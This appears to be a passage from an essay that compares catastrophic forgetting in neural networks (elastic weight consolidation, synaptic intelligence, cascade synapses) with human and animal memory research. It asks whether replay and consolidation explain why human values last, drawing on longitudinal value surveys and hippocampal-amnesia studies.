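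In *Cascade models of synaptically stored memories* (2005), Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed giving each synapse hidden states. Each synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength has several levels, and deeper levels are harder to leave. If a memory requires a synapse to be strong and it already is, the synapse may move down a level. Some synapses therefore change easily while others preserve old memories. When all synapses change with the same fixed probability q, each new memory shrinks an older memory's trace by the same proportion, so at q = 0.5 only about a thousandth is left after ten memories. In the cascade model, the proportion lost with each new memory gets smaller over time.

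Marcus Benna and Fusi improved on this in *Computational principles of synaptic memory consolidation* (2016). They compared their synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes, each beaker larger and each tube narrower than the one before. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's visible strength. Learning adds or removes liquid there, and the change slowly spreads to the larger beakers. If uₖ is the level in beaker k, Cₖ its size and gₖ the width of the tube to the next beaker, then

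Cₖ × (rate of change of uₖ) = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ(uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

The liquid can flow both ways. After a brief disturbance to the first beaker, the deeper ones push its level back towards where it was, which can partly restore old learning. A memory's trace starts at about √N and falls roughly as 1/√t, so it reaches the noise level only when t is close to N.

| Synapse model | How memory lifetime grows with N synapses | Effect of 100 times as many synapses | Initial strength of a memory |
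|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, fast learning | log N | A few more memories | High |
| Two states, learning slowed to suit N | √N | About 10 times as long | Barely above noise |
| Cascade | About √N | About 10 times as long | High |
| Benna and Fusi | Almost N | Almost 100 times as long | High |

These lifetimes assume that memories are random and unrelated and that an observer can read every synapse. A brain or network that has to use its memories would do worse. The hidden variables might correspond to molecular processes such as those behind early and late potentiation, but nobody has found a chain of them with the predicted sizes. In 2018 Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath built Benna and Fusi's model synapses into artificial networks that learned by trial and error, and the networks forgot less when their tasks changed.

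### Elastic weight consolidation

The most influential attempt to copy this protection in artificial networks is elastic weight consolidation, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017) by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues. The method slows learning on the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. The paper cites the mouse experiments on lasting spines as its inspiration.

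Suppose a network has learned task A, ending at weights w*, and now has to learn task B. Ideally, it would minimize the sum of the two losses, but it no longer has the examples from A. It can still estimate A's loss near w* with the curvature formula from the earlier discussion of steep and flat directions:

L_A(w) ≈ L_A(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The first term on the right is constant, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. Training on B can therefore minimize L_B(w) plus the second term, where the curvature table H replaces the missing examples.

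The difficulty is the size of H, which has an entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the entries that pair each weight with itself, one per weight, and minimizes

L_B(w) + Σᵢ ½ λ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimate Fᵢ by the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's outputs as that weight changes. For a well-trained network, the Fisher information is close to the curvature of the loss, and calculating it requires only ordinary gradients.

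They derive the same penalty from probability theory. After training on A, some settings of the weights are more probable than others. If a separate bell curve for each weight describes these probabilities, the curve is narrow for an important weight and wide for an unimportant one. The negative logarithm of each curve gives the penalty, a squared distance from the curve's centre.

### The penalty in the two-weight example

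The two-weight unit shows what this approximation leaves out. After task A its weights are (0.5, 0.5), and a change in either weight changes A's output by the same amount, so both importances are 1. The loss on B is ½w₁². With λ = 1, the unit has to minimize

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The slope for w₁ is w₁ + (w₁ − 0.5), which is zero at w₁ = 0.25. The weight w₂ stays at 0.5. The unit ends at (0.25, 0.5) and gets both tasks partly wrong.

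| Penalty while training on B | Final weights | Output on A (correct: 1) | Output on B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| One importance per weight, λ = 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One importance per weight, λ = 3 | (0.375, 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Full curvature table, λ = 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The errors on the two tasks add up to 0.5 whatever the value of λ, so a stronger penalty only moves error from task A to task B. A very strong penalty would leave the weights at (0.5, 0.5), which is a case of entrenchment.

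With the full table, where every entry is 1, the penalty is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is exactly the loss on A. The unit then settles at (0, 1) and solves both tasks. The extra entries allow a fall in one weight to offset a rise in the other when the penalty is calculated. With only one importance per weight, the penalty is 0.25 both for a change of (−0.5, +0.5), which leaves A's loss unchanged, and for a change of (−0.5, −0.5), which raises it by 0.5.

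Importances for individual weights work much better when the network has weights to spare. Suppose the unit has a third weight, starting at zero, for an input that is 0 in task A and 1 in task B. Plain training on B would end at (0.25, 0.5, −0.25) and lower the output on A to 0.75. The third weight has no importance for A, so with the penalty only that weight changes. The unit ends at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and gets both tasks right. This case most resembles the mice, in which learning a second skill mainly strengthened spines that the first had not.

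Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games, switching between them, and the penalty let it learn several games that it would otherwise have kept forgetting. It still did worse than ten separate networks. Changing weights that the Fisher information rated as unimportant could also damage performance, so the importance estimates were incomplete. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018), Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber kept a compressed record of how weights within the same layer interact. Their network learned 50 versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and ended with over 90 percent accuracy across them, substantially better than methods that treat each weight separately. The missing entries therefore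 matter in networks with far more than two weights.

### Synaptic intelligence

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), by Friedemann Zenke, Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli, introduced another way to measure a weight's importance. Elastic weight consolidation measures the curvature once, after training on the old task. Synaptic intelligence keeps a running total throughout training of how much each weight's movements have reduced the loss. At the end of the task, it divides this total by the square of the distance the weight has moved, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the weight's importance Ωᵢ, and the penalty is cΩᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², where c sets the penalty's strength.

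When the two-weight unit learned task A, its loss fell from 0.5 to 0. The weights moved together, so each accounts for half the fall, or 0.25. Each moved by 0.5, so its importance is 0.25/0.5² = 1, ignoring the small constant. With c = ½, the penalty is the same as in elastic weight consolidation with λ = 1, and the unit again ends at (0.25, 0.5). Synaptic intelligence measures importance differently but still assigns one number to each weight, so it can't represent two changes that cancel out.

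Developers need examples of the old task to calculate the Fisher information for an existing model. Synaptic intelligence does not require returning to those examples, but the developer has to record the totals while the model is first learning. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model will probably not have those totals.

### How close the copy is

A weight under either penalty is somewhat like a synapse with hidden states. Besides the weight's current value, the network stores an old value and a measure of how firmly to hold the weight to it. But the theoretical synapses of Fusi and colleagues become stable through their own history of changes, without needing a signal that one task has ended and another has begun. In the standard form of elastic weight consolidation, an engineer decides when a task is over, calculates the importance of each weight and stores the old values.

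The penalties also use a different criterion for protection from the one the biological evidence suggests. They protect a weight according to how much changing it would harm an old task, while a synapse's protection seems to depend on several influences, including repeated practice, new proteins and other events around the same time. The evidence doesn't show that a synapse can calculate the harm its own change would do. The mice also reduced interference by changing different synapses for different skills, whereas a penalty discourages changes to important weights without directing new learning to particular ones.

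The basic penalty also has nothing like reconsolidation. It keeps holding weights near their old values even if the old learning turns out to be wrong, unless someone loosens it, and every further task with its own penalty adds more constraints. The choice of old task is therefore important for a chat model. If developers calculate the importance of each weight from examples of refusing harmful requests, the penalty will protect the weights behind those refusals, including any that also make the model refuse harmless requests.

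## Do brains ever forget catastrophically?

Premise 2 of the argument from memory holds that brains have mechanisms that prevent overwriting. Replay, stabilized synapses and having two learning systems are plausible candidates, but they don't protect memories completely. Rats, monkeys and people all show severe interference in some conditions, and those conditions indicate what the protection depends on.

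### Rats that relearned an interval from scratch

In a test called the peak procedure, a rat learns to press a lever for food that becomes available after a fixed time, and researchers record how fast it presses at each moment. The rat presses fastest when it most expects food, so the timing of this peak shows the interval it has learned.

By the late 1990s, researchers had taught rats intervals of 40 and 8 seconds in two ways. Some rats learned 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again. The peak in their responses moved gradually each time, and the return to 40 seconds was no faster than the earlier change to 8, so learning the second interval seemed to have erased the first. Other rats learned both intervals together, with food arriving sometimes after 8 seconds and sometimes after 40. The researchers then rewarded only the longer wait until the peak at 8 seconds disappeared. When they brought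 back the 8-second interval, and later returned to 40, these rats adjusted quickly both times. A simple network would behave in much the same way.

Rats have a hippocampus and a neocortex, so having two learning systems isn't enough to prevent this kind of loss. However, the comparison has a weakness, because it sets a change from a long wait to a short one against a change from short to long. If rats find it harder to lengthen a wait than to shorten it, some savings could have gone unnoticed. A better control would be rats that had learned to wait 8 seconds and were learning 40 seconds for the first time. Losing the old interval also did the rats little harm, since it was no longer correct for that lever.

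### Hands that lose their skill through practice

Focal hand dystonia is a loss of control over the fingers, often during a single well-practised skill. It affects 1 to 2 percent of professional musicians. A pianist with the condition may be unable to bend the fourth finger without also bending the fifth. In 1995, McClelland and colleagues suggested that it might be a human case of damage from focused, repetitive learning, and that varied practice could reverse the damage.

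*A primate genesis model of focal dystonia and repetitive strain injury* (Byl, Merzenich and Jenkins, 1996) reports inducing a similar condition in two owl monkeys. Each monkey held a hand grip that sprang open and shut, repeating the movement 1,100 to 3,000 times a day. At first the monkeys succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of trials. One was failing more than half of them within 12 weeks, and the other within 25.

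The researchers then mapped the area of cortex that receives touch signals from the hand. A neuron there normally responds to a small patch of skin. In the trained monkeys the patches were 10 to 20 times larger than normal, and many covered a whole finger or parts of several. Byl and colleagues attribute this to the cortex's tendency to merge signals that arrive within about 10 to 100 milliseconds of each other and to separate those that arrive further apart. The grip opened all the fingers within 16 milliseconds, thousands of times. Ordinary hand use is more varied and makes the map sharper.

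This resembles the focused training in the penguin simulation, but the monkeys had no second task to learn, and the damage took weeks to develop. One monkey in a later experiment did the same training without developing dystonia, although many of its measurements resembled those of the affected animals. Blake, Byl and colleagues suggest in *Sensory representation abnormalities that parallel focal hand dystonia in a primate model* that a blurred map makes movement abnormal, and that the abnormal movement blurs the map further.

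It is less clear that the same thing happens in people. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* reports that the areas for different fingers lay closer together in musicians with dystonia than in non-musicians, but years of playing alone could explain that. In *Intact finger representation within primary sensorimotor cortex of musician's dystonia*, Sadnicka, Wiestler and colleagues (2023) made the fairer comparison, between nine musicians with dystonia and eight healthy ones, and found no difference in their finger maps. They also point out that a blurred map should impair everything the fingers do, whereas many patients type normally, and some struggle only with a particular sequence, such as an ascending scale. They suspect a fault in how the brain encodes the skill itself.

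Two other findings still give the older explanation some support. *Boundaries of task-specificity* reports that musicians with dystonia move the fingers of both hands slightly less independently, even when they aren't playing. Asghar, Sanchez-Panchuelo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the digit organisation of focal hand dystonia using 7T functional MRI*, used a more powerful scanner and found that the fingers were mapped in their normal order, but the maps of affected hands were more disordered. They had usable scans from only four patients.

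The evidence for reversal is also modest. In *Sensory Training for Patients with Focal Hand Dystonia*, Frucht describes a study in which patients practised reading Braille every day. Their scores on dystonia rating scales improved, but they didn't feel they could do more with their hands, and several got worse again when they stopped practising. The monkey experiments are good evidence that attentive repetition without variety can degrade what a brain has learned, but it is unsettled whether musicians lose their skill in the same way.

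### Infants who saw cats and then dogs

Infants look longer at things they find unfamiliar, so researchers can use looking time to test what an infant has learned. Infants of three to four months who have seen a series of cat photographs look longer at a new dog than at a new cat. Infants who have seen a series of dogs do not look longer at a new cat than at a new dog, probably because dogs vary more. On measurements such as ear length and nose width, most of the cats in the photographs fell within the range of the dogs, but most of the dogs fell outside the range of the cats.

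Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002), in *Asymmetric interference in 3- to 4-month-olds’ sequential category learning*, trained a small network to reproduce ten such measurements of each animal. After learning about cats, the network made much larger errors on a new dog than on a new cat. Training it on four dogs almost removed the difference, mainly because its errors on cats grew. Learning about cats did not harm what it had already learned about dogs, because a cat's measurements were already plausible for a dog. If infants learn in the same way, learning about dogs should interfere with what they have learned about cats, but not the reverse. Under an earlier theory, a second category should help infants by giving them something to contrast with the first.

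The researchers then tested 48 infants. Those who saw twelve cats spent 57 percent of the next test looking at the new dog. After they had looked at dogs for 30 seconds, this fell to 47 percent, which is no preference. Infants who saw dogs first had no significant preference in either test.

The result for cats confirmed a prediction that nobody had tested in infants. The other half of the asymmetry has less support, because infants who saw dogs first had no preference to lose. They would have looked the same way even if seeing cats had disrupted everything they had learned about dogs. Mareschal and colleagues also limit their conclusion to short-term visual memory, which is vulnerable to interference in adults too. Other measures show that infants have robust long-term memories.

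### People and networks on the same tasks

A more direct test is to give people and networks identical training. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, did this with 305 adults, pairing each with a network that received the same trials in the same order. Participants placed plants on a circular dial, first at their summer location and then at their winter location. In task A, the angle from the summer location to the winter one was the same for all six plants, for example 120° clockwise. Task B used six new plants. Its angle was the same as in task A for one group, differed by 30° for the Near group and by 180° for the Far group. Nobody told the participants that the task had changed.

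Everyone then returned to the plants from task A, without feedback on the winter locations, so that the researchers could see which rule they used. Networks in the Near group had learned task B quickly, but applied its rule to all the old plants. Networks in the Far group had learned task B more slowly and went back to the old rule without any loss. In the Near group, the hidden units represented old and new plants along the same two dimensions of activity, so changing the rule for the new plants also changed it for the old ones. In the Far group, the networks represented the new plants along two further dimensions at right angles to the first two, so learning the new rule did not change the old one.

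People showed the same trade-off in a weaker form. They learned task B more easily when its rule was similar to the old one, but were then more likely to misapply it to the old plants. This held in both the first sample and a replication. The Near group divided sharply, though. Of the 80 who had learned task B, 38 used the new rule on the old plants, and 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the former lumpers and the latter splitters.

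They could produce a similar division in networks by changing the size of the starting weights. With small starting weights, a network has to build patterns that reflect the structure of the task (a "rich" solution). With large ones, it can use the random, distinct patterns it already has for each plant (a "lazy" solution).

| Measure in the Near condition | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
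|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in winter accuracy when task B began | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy on a plant with no winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Probability of using the new rule on old plants | Low | High | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Lumpers generalized better than splitters but forgot more and were worse at remembering individual plants. Splitters were also more accurate at recalling whether a plant came from the first or second half of the study (90 percent, compared with 76 percent for lumpers). Lazy networks matched the splitters better than networks with replay, elastic weight consolidation or separate modules did. The experiment took about 35 minutes, which left little time for consolidation, and the splitters probably avoided interference by memorizing.

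Interference in the Near group caused fairly small errors. The new rule put each old plant only 30° from its correct place, and the largest possible error was 180°. People in the Far group, who would have made the largest errors by using the wrong rule, seldom used it. The experiment also measured which rule people used, not which rules they could recall, so a lumper may have remembered the old rule perfectly well and assumed that the new one now applied to every plant.

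### When practising one task at a time works better

Although interleaved learning rescues networks, people sometimes learn two tasks better one after the other.

The best-known demonstration is the picture-sorting experiment mentioned earlier, from *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018). Participants decided which trees to plant in two gardens. Leafy trees might do well in one garden and trees with many branches in the other, and participants had to learn this from feedback. Everyone had 200 training trials per garden. One group did all the trials for one garden before starting on the other, a second switched at random, a third switched every 2 trials, and a fourth switched every 20. The final test mixed both gardens, used new trees and gave no feedback.

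The group that had switched only once did best overall, clearly ahead of the group trained at random. It did better even on test trials where the garden had just changed, although the other group had practised such changes throughout training. People trained at random more often blended the two rules into a single compromise between leafiness and branchiness. An ordinary image network, by contrast, learned both tasks almost perfectly when they were mixed, but fell to chance on the first task after learning them one after the other.

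The advantage disappeared when each rule depended on a combination of leafiness and branchiness that was hard to put into words. People trained on one garden at a time still drew the boundaries between good and bad trees more accurately, but they made more random errors, so the groups were equally accurate overall. With the simpler rules, the advantage was greatest for people who tended to arrange the trees by leafiness and branchiness before training. Giving the network similar knowledge, by first training it to reconstruct pictures of trees, reduced its forgetting but did not eliminate it. The comparison between networks and people is also limited, because the networks started from random weights and needed 10,000 trials per task, while the adults had been looking at trees all their lives.

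*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (Beukers, Collin and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect with stories. Each story's setting, a brew house or a café, determined which events followed which, and readers predicted the next event from two options. After 160 stories, they took a test that mixed the two settings at random. Readers who had seen the stories in blocks of 40 with the same setting were right 88 percent of the time, against 59 percent for readers whose stories had alternated between settings. A replication found 90 and 65 percent. A standard network again did better with alternation.

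Beukers and colleagues think that a run of similar stories builds firm expectations, so the first story of the other kind is a large surprise. The surprise prompts the reader to start a separate mental model instead of revising the old one. When the stories alternate, expectations never become firm enough for a large surprise, and readers end up with one muddled model. This account predicts that blocks of similar stories help more early in training than later, and a further experiment confirmed this prediction.

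*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* offers another explanation. Its network has a task signal that fades slowly, so when tasks switch rapidly, the signal for one garden is still present when the other appears. A second learning rule links particular units to particular tasks. With long blocks, the signals stay separate, so this rule can give each task its own units.

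None of this shows that separate blocks are best in general. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* cites evidence that variety helps people learn sports, foreign languages and mathematical concepts. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* suggests that long blocks of movement practice may leave memories more vulnerable to interference than short, interleaved sessions. Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, found that people who interleaved two tasks did worse when the tasks had similar structures than when they had different ones. In *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model*, the better schedule depends on how strongly the model predicts that its current situation will continue.

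People can also avoid interference without interleaved practice by keeping tasks apart, at least within a single session. This doesn't refute complementary learning systems theory, since the hippocampus could keep the two tasks apart at first and the brain could still mix them during later sleep. But if someone learns two tasks in turn and still performs both well, that is not by itself evidence of replay, because separation could explain it too.

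### Where the difference lies

Similarity between tasks can help or harm, depending on what is similar. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, a mathematical study of simple networks, reports that similar inputs requiring dissimilar responses are disastrous, while dissimilar inputs requiring similar responses are relatively benign. In an extreme case, the two-weight unit receives the input (1, 1) in both tasks, but the correct output is 1 in task A and 0 in task B. Training on B then changes the output on A from 1 to 0. Interleaving the tasks can't help, because no weights satisfy both, so the output hovers around 0.5.

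The unit needs a cue, so let a third input be 1 in task A and 0 in task B. The weights (0, 0, 1) then solve both tasks, and interleaved training can find a solution. But if the unit learns A first, all three weights rise to ⅓, and training on B then lowers the first two to zero. The output on A falls to ⅓, so the unit loses most of task A despite having a cue that distinguishes the tasks perfectly. The same thing happened to McCloskey and Cohen's network when it learned two word lists, but not to people.

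People seem to make much better use of cues. Participants in the tree experiment had a picture of each garden, and readers had the name of the café. The rats had the same lever throughout and could tell which interval applied only from the arrival of food. When a cue is missing or easy to overlook, people become more like networks, as the lumpers did.

Brains and networks therefore seem to differ in degree in their vulnerability to forgetting. Both benefit from reusing old learning, but that reuse also causes interference, and both can forget severely when new information contradicts old information without a clear cue. Repetition without variety also harms both, although in monkeys this took weeks. Blocked training has opposite effects on people and standard networks, which is closer to a difference in kind, but networks with a few added mechanisms can show the human pattern.

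Brains reduce overwriting but don't rule it out, so premise 2 holds in a weaker form. The cases here are only indirect evidence for the mechanisms behind that protection, because researchers didn't switch off a mechanism in any of them. Cichon and Gan's treadmill experiment with mice came closer to such a test. The human experiments also lasted only a session, too short to show what sleep and years of consolidation add. Over years, people can lose even something as thoroughly learned as a first language, as some children do after adoption abroad.

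## Do replay and consolidation explain why human values last?

Premise 3 of the argument from memory is that human values last because brains have mechanisms that prevent overwriting. The evidence for those mechanisms comes mostly from studies of memory for routes, facts, fears and skills. Before asking whether they protect values too, we need to know how stable values are.

### How much adult values change

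A group's average can change while everyone keeps the same rank. If every member of a choir comes to care a little less about wealth, the average falls, but the member who cared most about it still cares most. If half the members come to care more and half less, the average may stay the same while people's ranks change. Psychologists measure how stable the ranks are with a rank-order correlation, which is 1 if nobody changes rank and about 0 if the later order is unrelated to the earlier one.

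Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch adults, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. On seven occasions the participants rated the importance of 36 items, such as "equality" and "an exciting life", which the researchers combined into nine values. The rank-order correlation between 2008 and 2020 averaged 0.44, and ranged from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction, which covers freedom and independence. The correlation between each person's own order of priorities in the two years averaged 0.61.

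| Generation | People | Keeping one's rank among others, 2008–2020 | Keeping one's own order of priorities, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1925–1945 | 285 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Born 1946–1964 | 865 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Born 1965–1979 | 343 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Born 1980–1992 | 106 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Inconsistent answers to the questionnaire probably explain much of why the 12-year correlation is as low as 0.44. Answers one year apart correlated at only 0.53 to 0.55, and answers three years apart at 0.53. If values were changing quickly, the correlation should have fallen more over three years. If values didn't change at all between neighbouring surveys, inconsistent answering alone would account for the correlation of 0.53. The same inconsistency would lower the 12-year figure, so the correlation between people's underlying values over 12 years would be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. Any real change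 between neighbouring surveys would make the true figure lower.

Average values changed mainly in the youngest generation. They came to care more about the welfare of others, independence and security, and less about excitement and power. The sample may make values look more stable than they are, because it included only people who answered all seven surveys. These people made up 24 percent of those who answered in 2008 and were older on average than the full group (50 years compared with 46). People whose lives changed most may have been the most likely to drop out.

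Other long studies find more change in adulthood. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German surveys, which followed peace activists for 18 years and a sample of the general population for 26. Average values continued to change up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. With age, people cared more about others and about tradition and security, and less about success and status. Smallenbroek and Stanciu then analysed 10,860 people from the Dutch survey panel that Leijen and colleagues had used, and report in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* that individuals' values change until late adulthood. Very few studies have followed adults for this long, and most earlier ones covered three years or less.

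AI safety researchers have also argued on online forums about whether human values are stable at all. One sceptical view is that people look back, pick out the values they still hold and call those their true values. Before reliable contraception, wanting sex and wanting children more or less went together. Many people who now have one without the other think they have kept what they really valued, but people surveyed beforehand would probably have been divided about that. A critic asked whether people who could take a pill to acquire any values, and who understood what each pill would do, would choose values almost completely at odds with their present ones. Most people presumably wouldn't, but this shows only that they want to keep their values. The surveys are better evidence, because participants rated the same list each time and could not leave out the values they had lost, but a questionnaire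 can't easily detect a change in what "equality" means to someone.

The surveys show that adults' priorities change slowly, and more in youth than later, but the surveys don't measure conduct. Someone can come to give kindness a lower priority and still never rob anyone, so firm limits on what people will do may be more stable than their priorities. A model's refusals are more like those limits than like priorities.

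### What the explanation requires

For replay or synaptic consolidation to explain this stability, four claims would have to be true:

1. People learn their values and store them in changeable synapses.
2. New learning would disturb those synapses if nothing protected them.
3. Replay or synaptic consolidation protects them.
4. Without that protection, people would lose their values.

There is good evidence that people learn at least some of their values. In the Dutch study, each younger generation cared more about pleasure and comfort than the one before, but this value did not change within any generation over the 12 years. A difference that depends on when people were born rather than their age probably comes from upbringing. Leijen and colleagues suggest that growing wealth and more attention to children may be responsible.

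Researchers know much less about where the brain stores values. Greene and Young (2020) conclude in a review that none of the neural systems behind moral thinking appears to be specifically moral. People also use these systems to assess food and money, work out what others intend and imagine distant events. Researchers could shrink the spines that held a mouse's skill on a rotating rod because they knew which part of the cortex to look at and which spines had recently grown stronger, but they have no comparable target for honesty.

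Evidence that new learning would disturb values is even weaker. People's values sometimes change after migration, university or the birth of a child, but these events bring new reasons, company and duties, so they are more like training on conflicting material than like taking a mathematics course. Peng and colleagues found that even unrelated tasks interfere with each other in deep networks, whereas mice often use different synapses for different skills, which may limit interference. To test whether unrelated learning disturbs people's values, a researcher would have to measure those values before and after a long course of study and compare any changes with those in similar people who didn't take the course.

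Researchers have not recorded the replay of a value, partly because it is hard to know what to look for. Synaptic consolidation probably plays some part, since anything a brain stores in its synapses for decades must depend on stable synapses or on some way of renewing them. But that is true of every lasting memory, so it doesn't explain why values would last longer than French learned at school.

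The claim that people would lose their values without protection is the easiest to test, because some people have lost most of the hippocampus, which produces replay.

### Values after damage to the hippocampus

H.M., whose surgery left him almost unable to form new memories, seems to have kept his values. The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, described him as courteous and altruistic, with high moral standards in his own conduct. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), when Corkin asked H.M. about his surgeon, he replied in part, "What he learned about me helped others too, I'm glad about that." Corkin's description is one researcher's impression, and nobody examined H.M.'s values systematically.

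*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports a more formal test of moral judgment. It compared five men whose hippocampus had shrunk on both sides after an autoimmune disease with eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. The participants read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take the action described in each. Some scenarios had no moral content. Others involved a plainly selfish act, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road to keep blood off the car's leather seats. In the "high-conflict" scenarios, the participant usually had to harm one person to save several, such as by shooting a dying crew member on a submarine so that the oxygen would last for the others.

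| Type of scenario | "Yes" answers, hippocampal patients | "Yes" answers, healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| No moral content | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Moral but impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low conflict | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, high conflict | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The patients differed significantly from the healthy men only in the high-conflict scenarios, where they were about half as likely to approve the harmful act. They gave fewer utilitarian answers, which accept the harm to save more lives, and more deontological ones, which refuse to do the harm. If losing hippocampal function had let new learning wear away the patients' values, we might expect them to object less to killing. Instead, they objected more than the healthy men did, and they refused every selfish act.

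Healthy men said the idea of killing someone appalled them at first, but they then pictured the scene and thought about the lives they would save. The patients mostly relied on a gut feeling and seldom pictured the scene in detail. Their skin also responded more strongly to all four types of scenario, a sign of greater emotional arousal. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not imagine the consequences vividly enough to overcome their first reaction. If so, hippocampal damage changed how the patients weighed two values, preventing harm and saving lives, without removing either.

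Another 2016 study, by Carl Craver and colleagues, did not find this tendency. Its participants included K.C., a Canadian man who had lost his memory for personal events after a motorcycle accident at age 30. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reports that K.C. strongly favoured utilitarian answers, explaining each time that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. The other patients had no preference this extreme, and one leaned towards deontological answers.

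McCormick and colleagues thought the wording might explain the difference, because Craver's group had asked what was morally acceptable rather than what the participant would do. Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane tested this idea in *Episodic processes in moral decisions* (2021) and found that the framing of the question made no difference to patients or healthy people. The patients were again less willing to accept harm for a greater good, except for one whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. K.C.'s damage was also unusually wide. After his death, Gao and colleagues found small injuries in his lower frontal lobes as well as severe loss in the hippocampus, and they suggest that this damage may be the simplest explanation for his answers.

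None of these studies tested the patients' moral judgment before their illness or injury, so K.C. may always have been inclined towards utilitarian answers. The groups were also very small. The men in McCormick and colleagues' study may have kept some replay, because they still had most of their hippocampal tissue. Their hippocampal volumes were 17 percent smaller than normal on the left and 12 percent smaller on the right, compared with reductions of 83 and 91 percent in K.C.

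The patients' characters did change in some ways. Relatives rated McCormick and colleagues' patients as more easily overwhelmed, more dependent and more withdrawn than before. K.C.'s accident also changed his personality. But becoming anxious or dependent is different from ceasing to care about other people. In one experiment, patients with hippocampal damage who learned that somebody had done something wrong lowered their opinion of that person even more than healthy people did.

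### When values change and memory survives

Damage outside the hippocampus can harm moral conduct far more than hippocampal damage does, while leaving memory largely intact. Frontotemporal dementia, a progressive disease of the frontal and temporal lobes, often makes people emotionally blunted and careless of others. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026) summarizes a comparison of three groups of 26 people: one with frontotemporal dementia, one with Alzheimer's disease and one healthy. All three groups knew the moral norms and could make impersonal moral judgments, but the frontotemporal group had particular trouble with quick, emotional judgments. Alzheimer's disease usually damages the hippocampal region early, so if values needed a healthy hippocampus, the Alzheimer's patients should have done at least as badly as the frontotemporal group.

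Relatives notice a similar difference. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes a 2015 study in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols examined how relatives saw changes in the identity of people with several degenerative diseases. Changes in moral traits did the most to make a patient seem like a different person, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity more than Alzheimer's disease did. The study is only indirect evidence about the patients' values, because it measured relatives' judgments of identity, and people give morality a great deal of weight in such judgments.

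The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people combine feelings and expected outcomes into a decision. Greene and Young report that adults with damage there make up to five times as many utilitarian judgments as others in high-conflict dilemmas. They also make poor decisions in daily life, though conventional tests of moral reasoning usually don't detect the problem. They can still say what is right, but they seem to lack the feelings that would make it matter to them when they decide.

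Damage in childhood has worse effects. Greene and Young describe people with early damage to this area as showing more psychopathic behaviour, and *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. One explanation is that people need this area to acquire values as well as to use them, so a child who loses it may never learn to care, while an adult has already learned not to hurt people. This supports the claim that people learn their values, but it suggests that feeling and reward matter more than hippocampal memory.

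These patients stop caring because disease or injury destroys frontal tissue, whatever they learn afterwards, whereas catastrophic forgetting results from new learning. They often still know moral rules. Their cases show that values depend on particular brain areas, which is compatible with almost any theory of how healthy brains keep their values.

### Why amnesia is an incomplete test

Amnesia removes much of the new learning that could overwrite old values, along with the replay and consolidation suspected of protecting them. Even a network with poor defences against forgetting keeps its first task if it never trains on a second. Similarly, H.M. formed so few new memories that there may have been little to overwrite his values.

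This confound is serious but not total, because people with amnesia do learn some things. K.C. learned to use a computer and picked up some new vocabulary. According to Gao and colleagues, he needed many repetitions and conditions that minimized interference between associations, as complementary learning systems theory predicts. He therefore learned the things least likely to disturb anything else.

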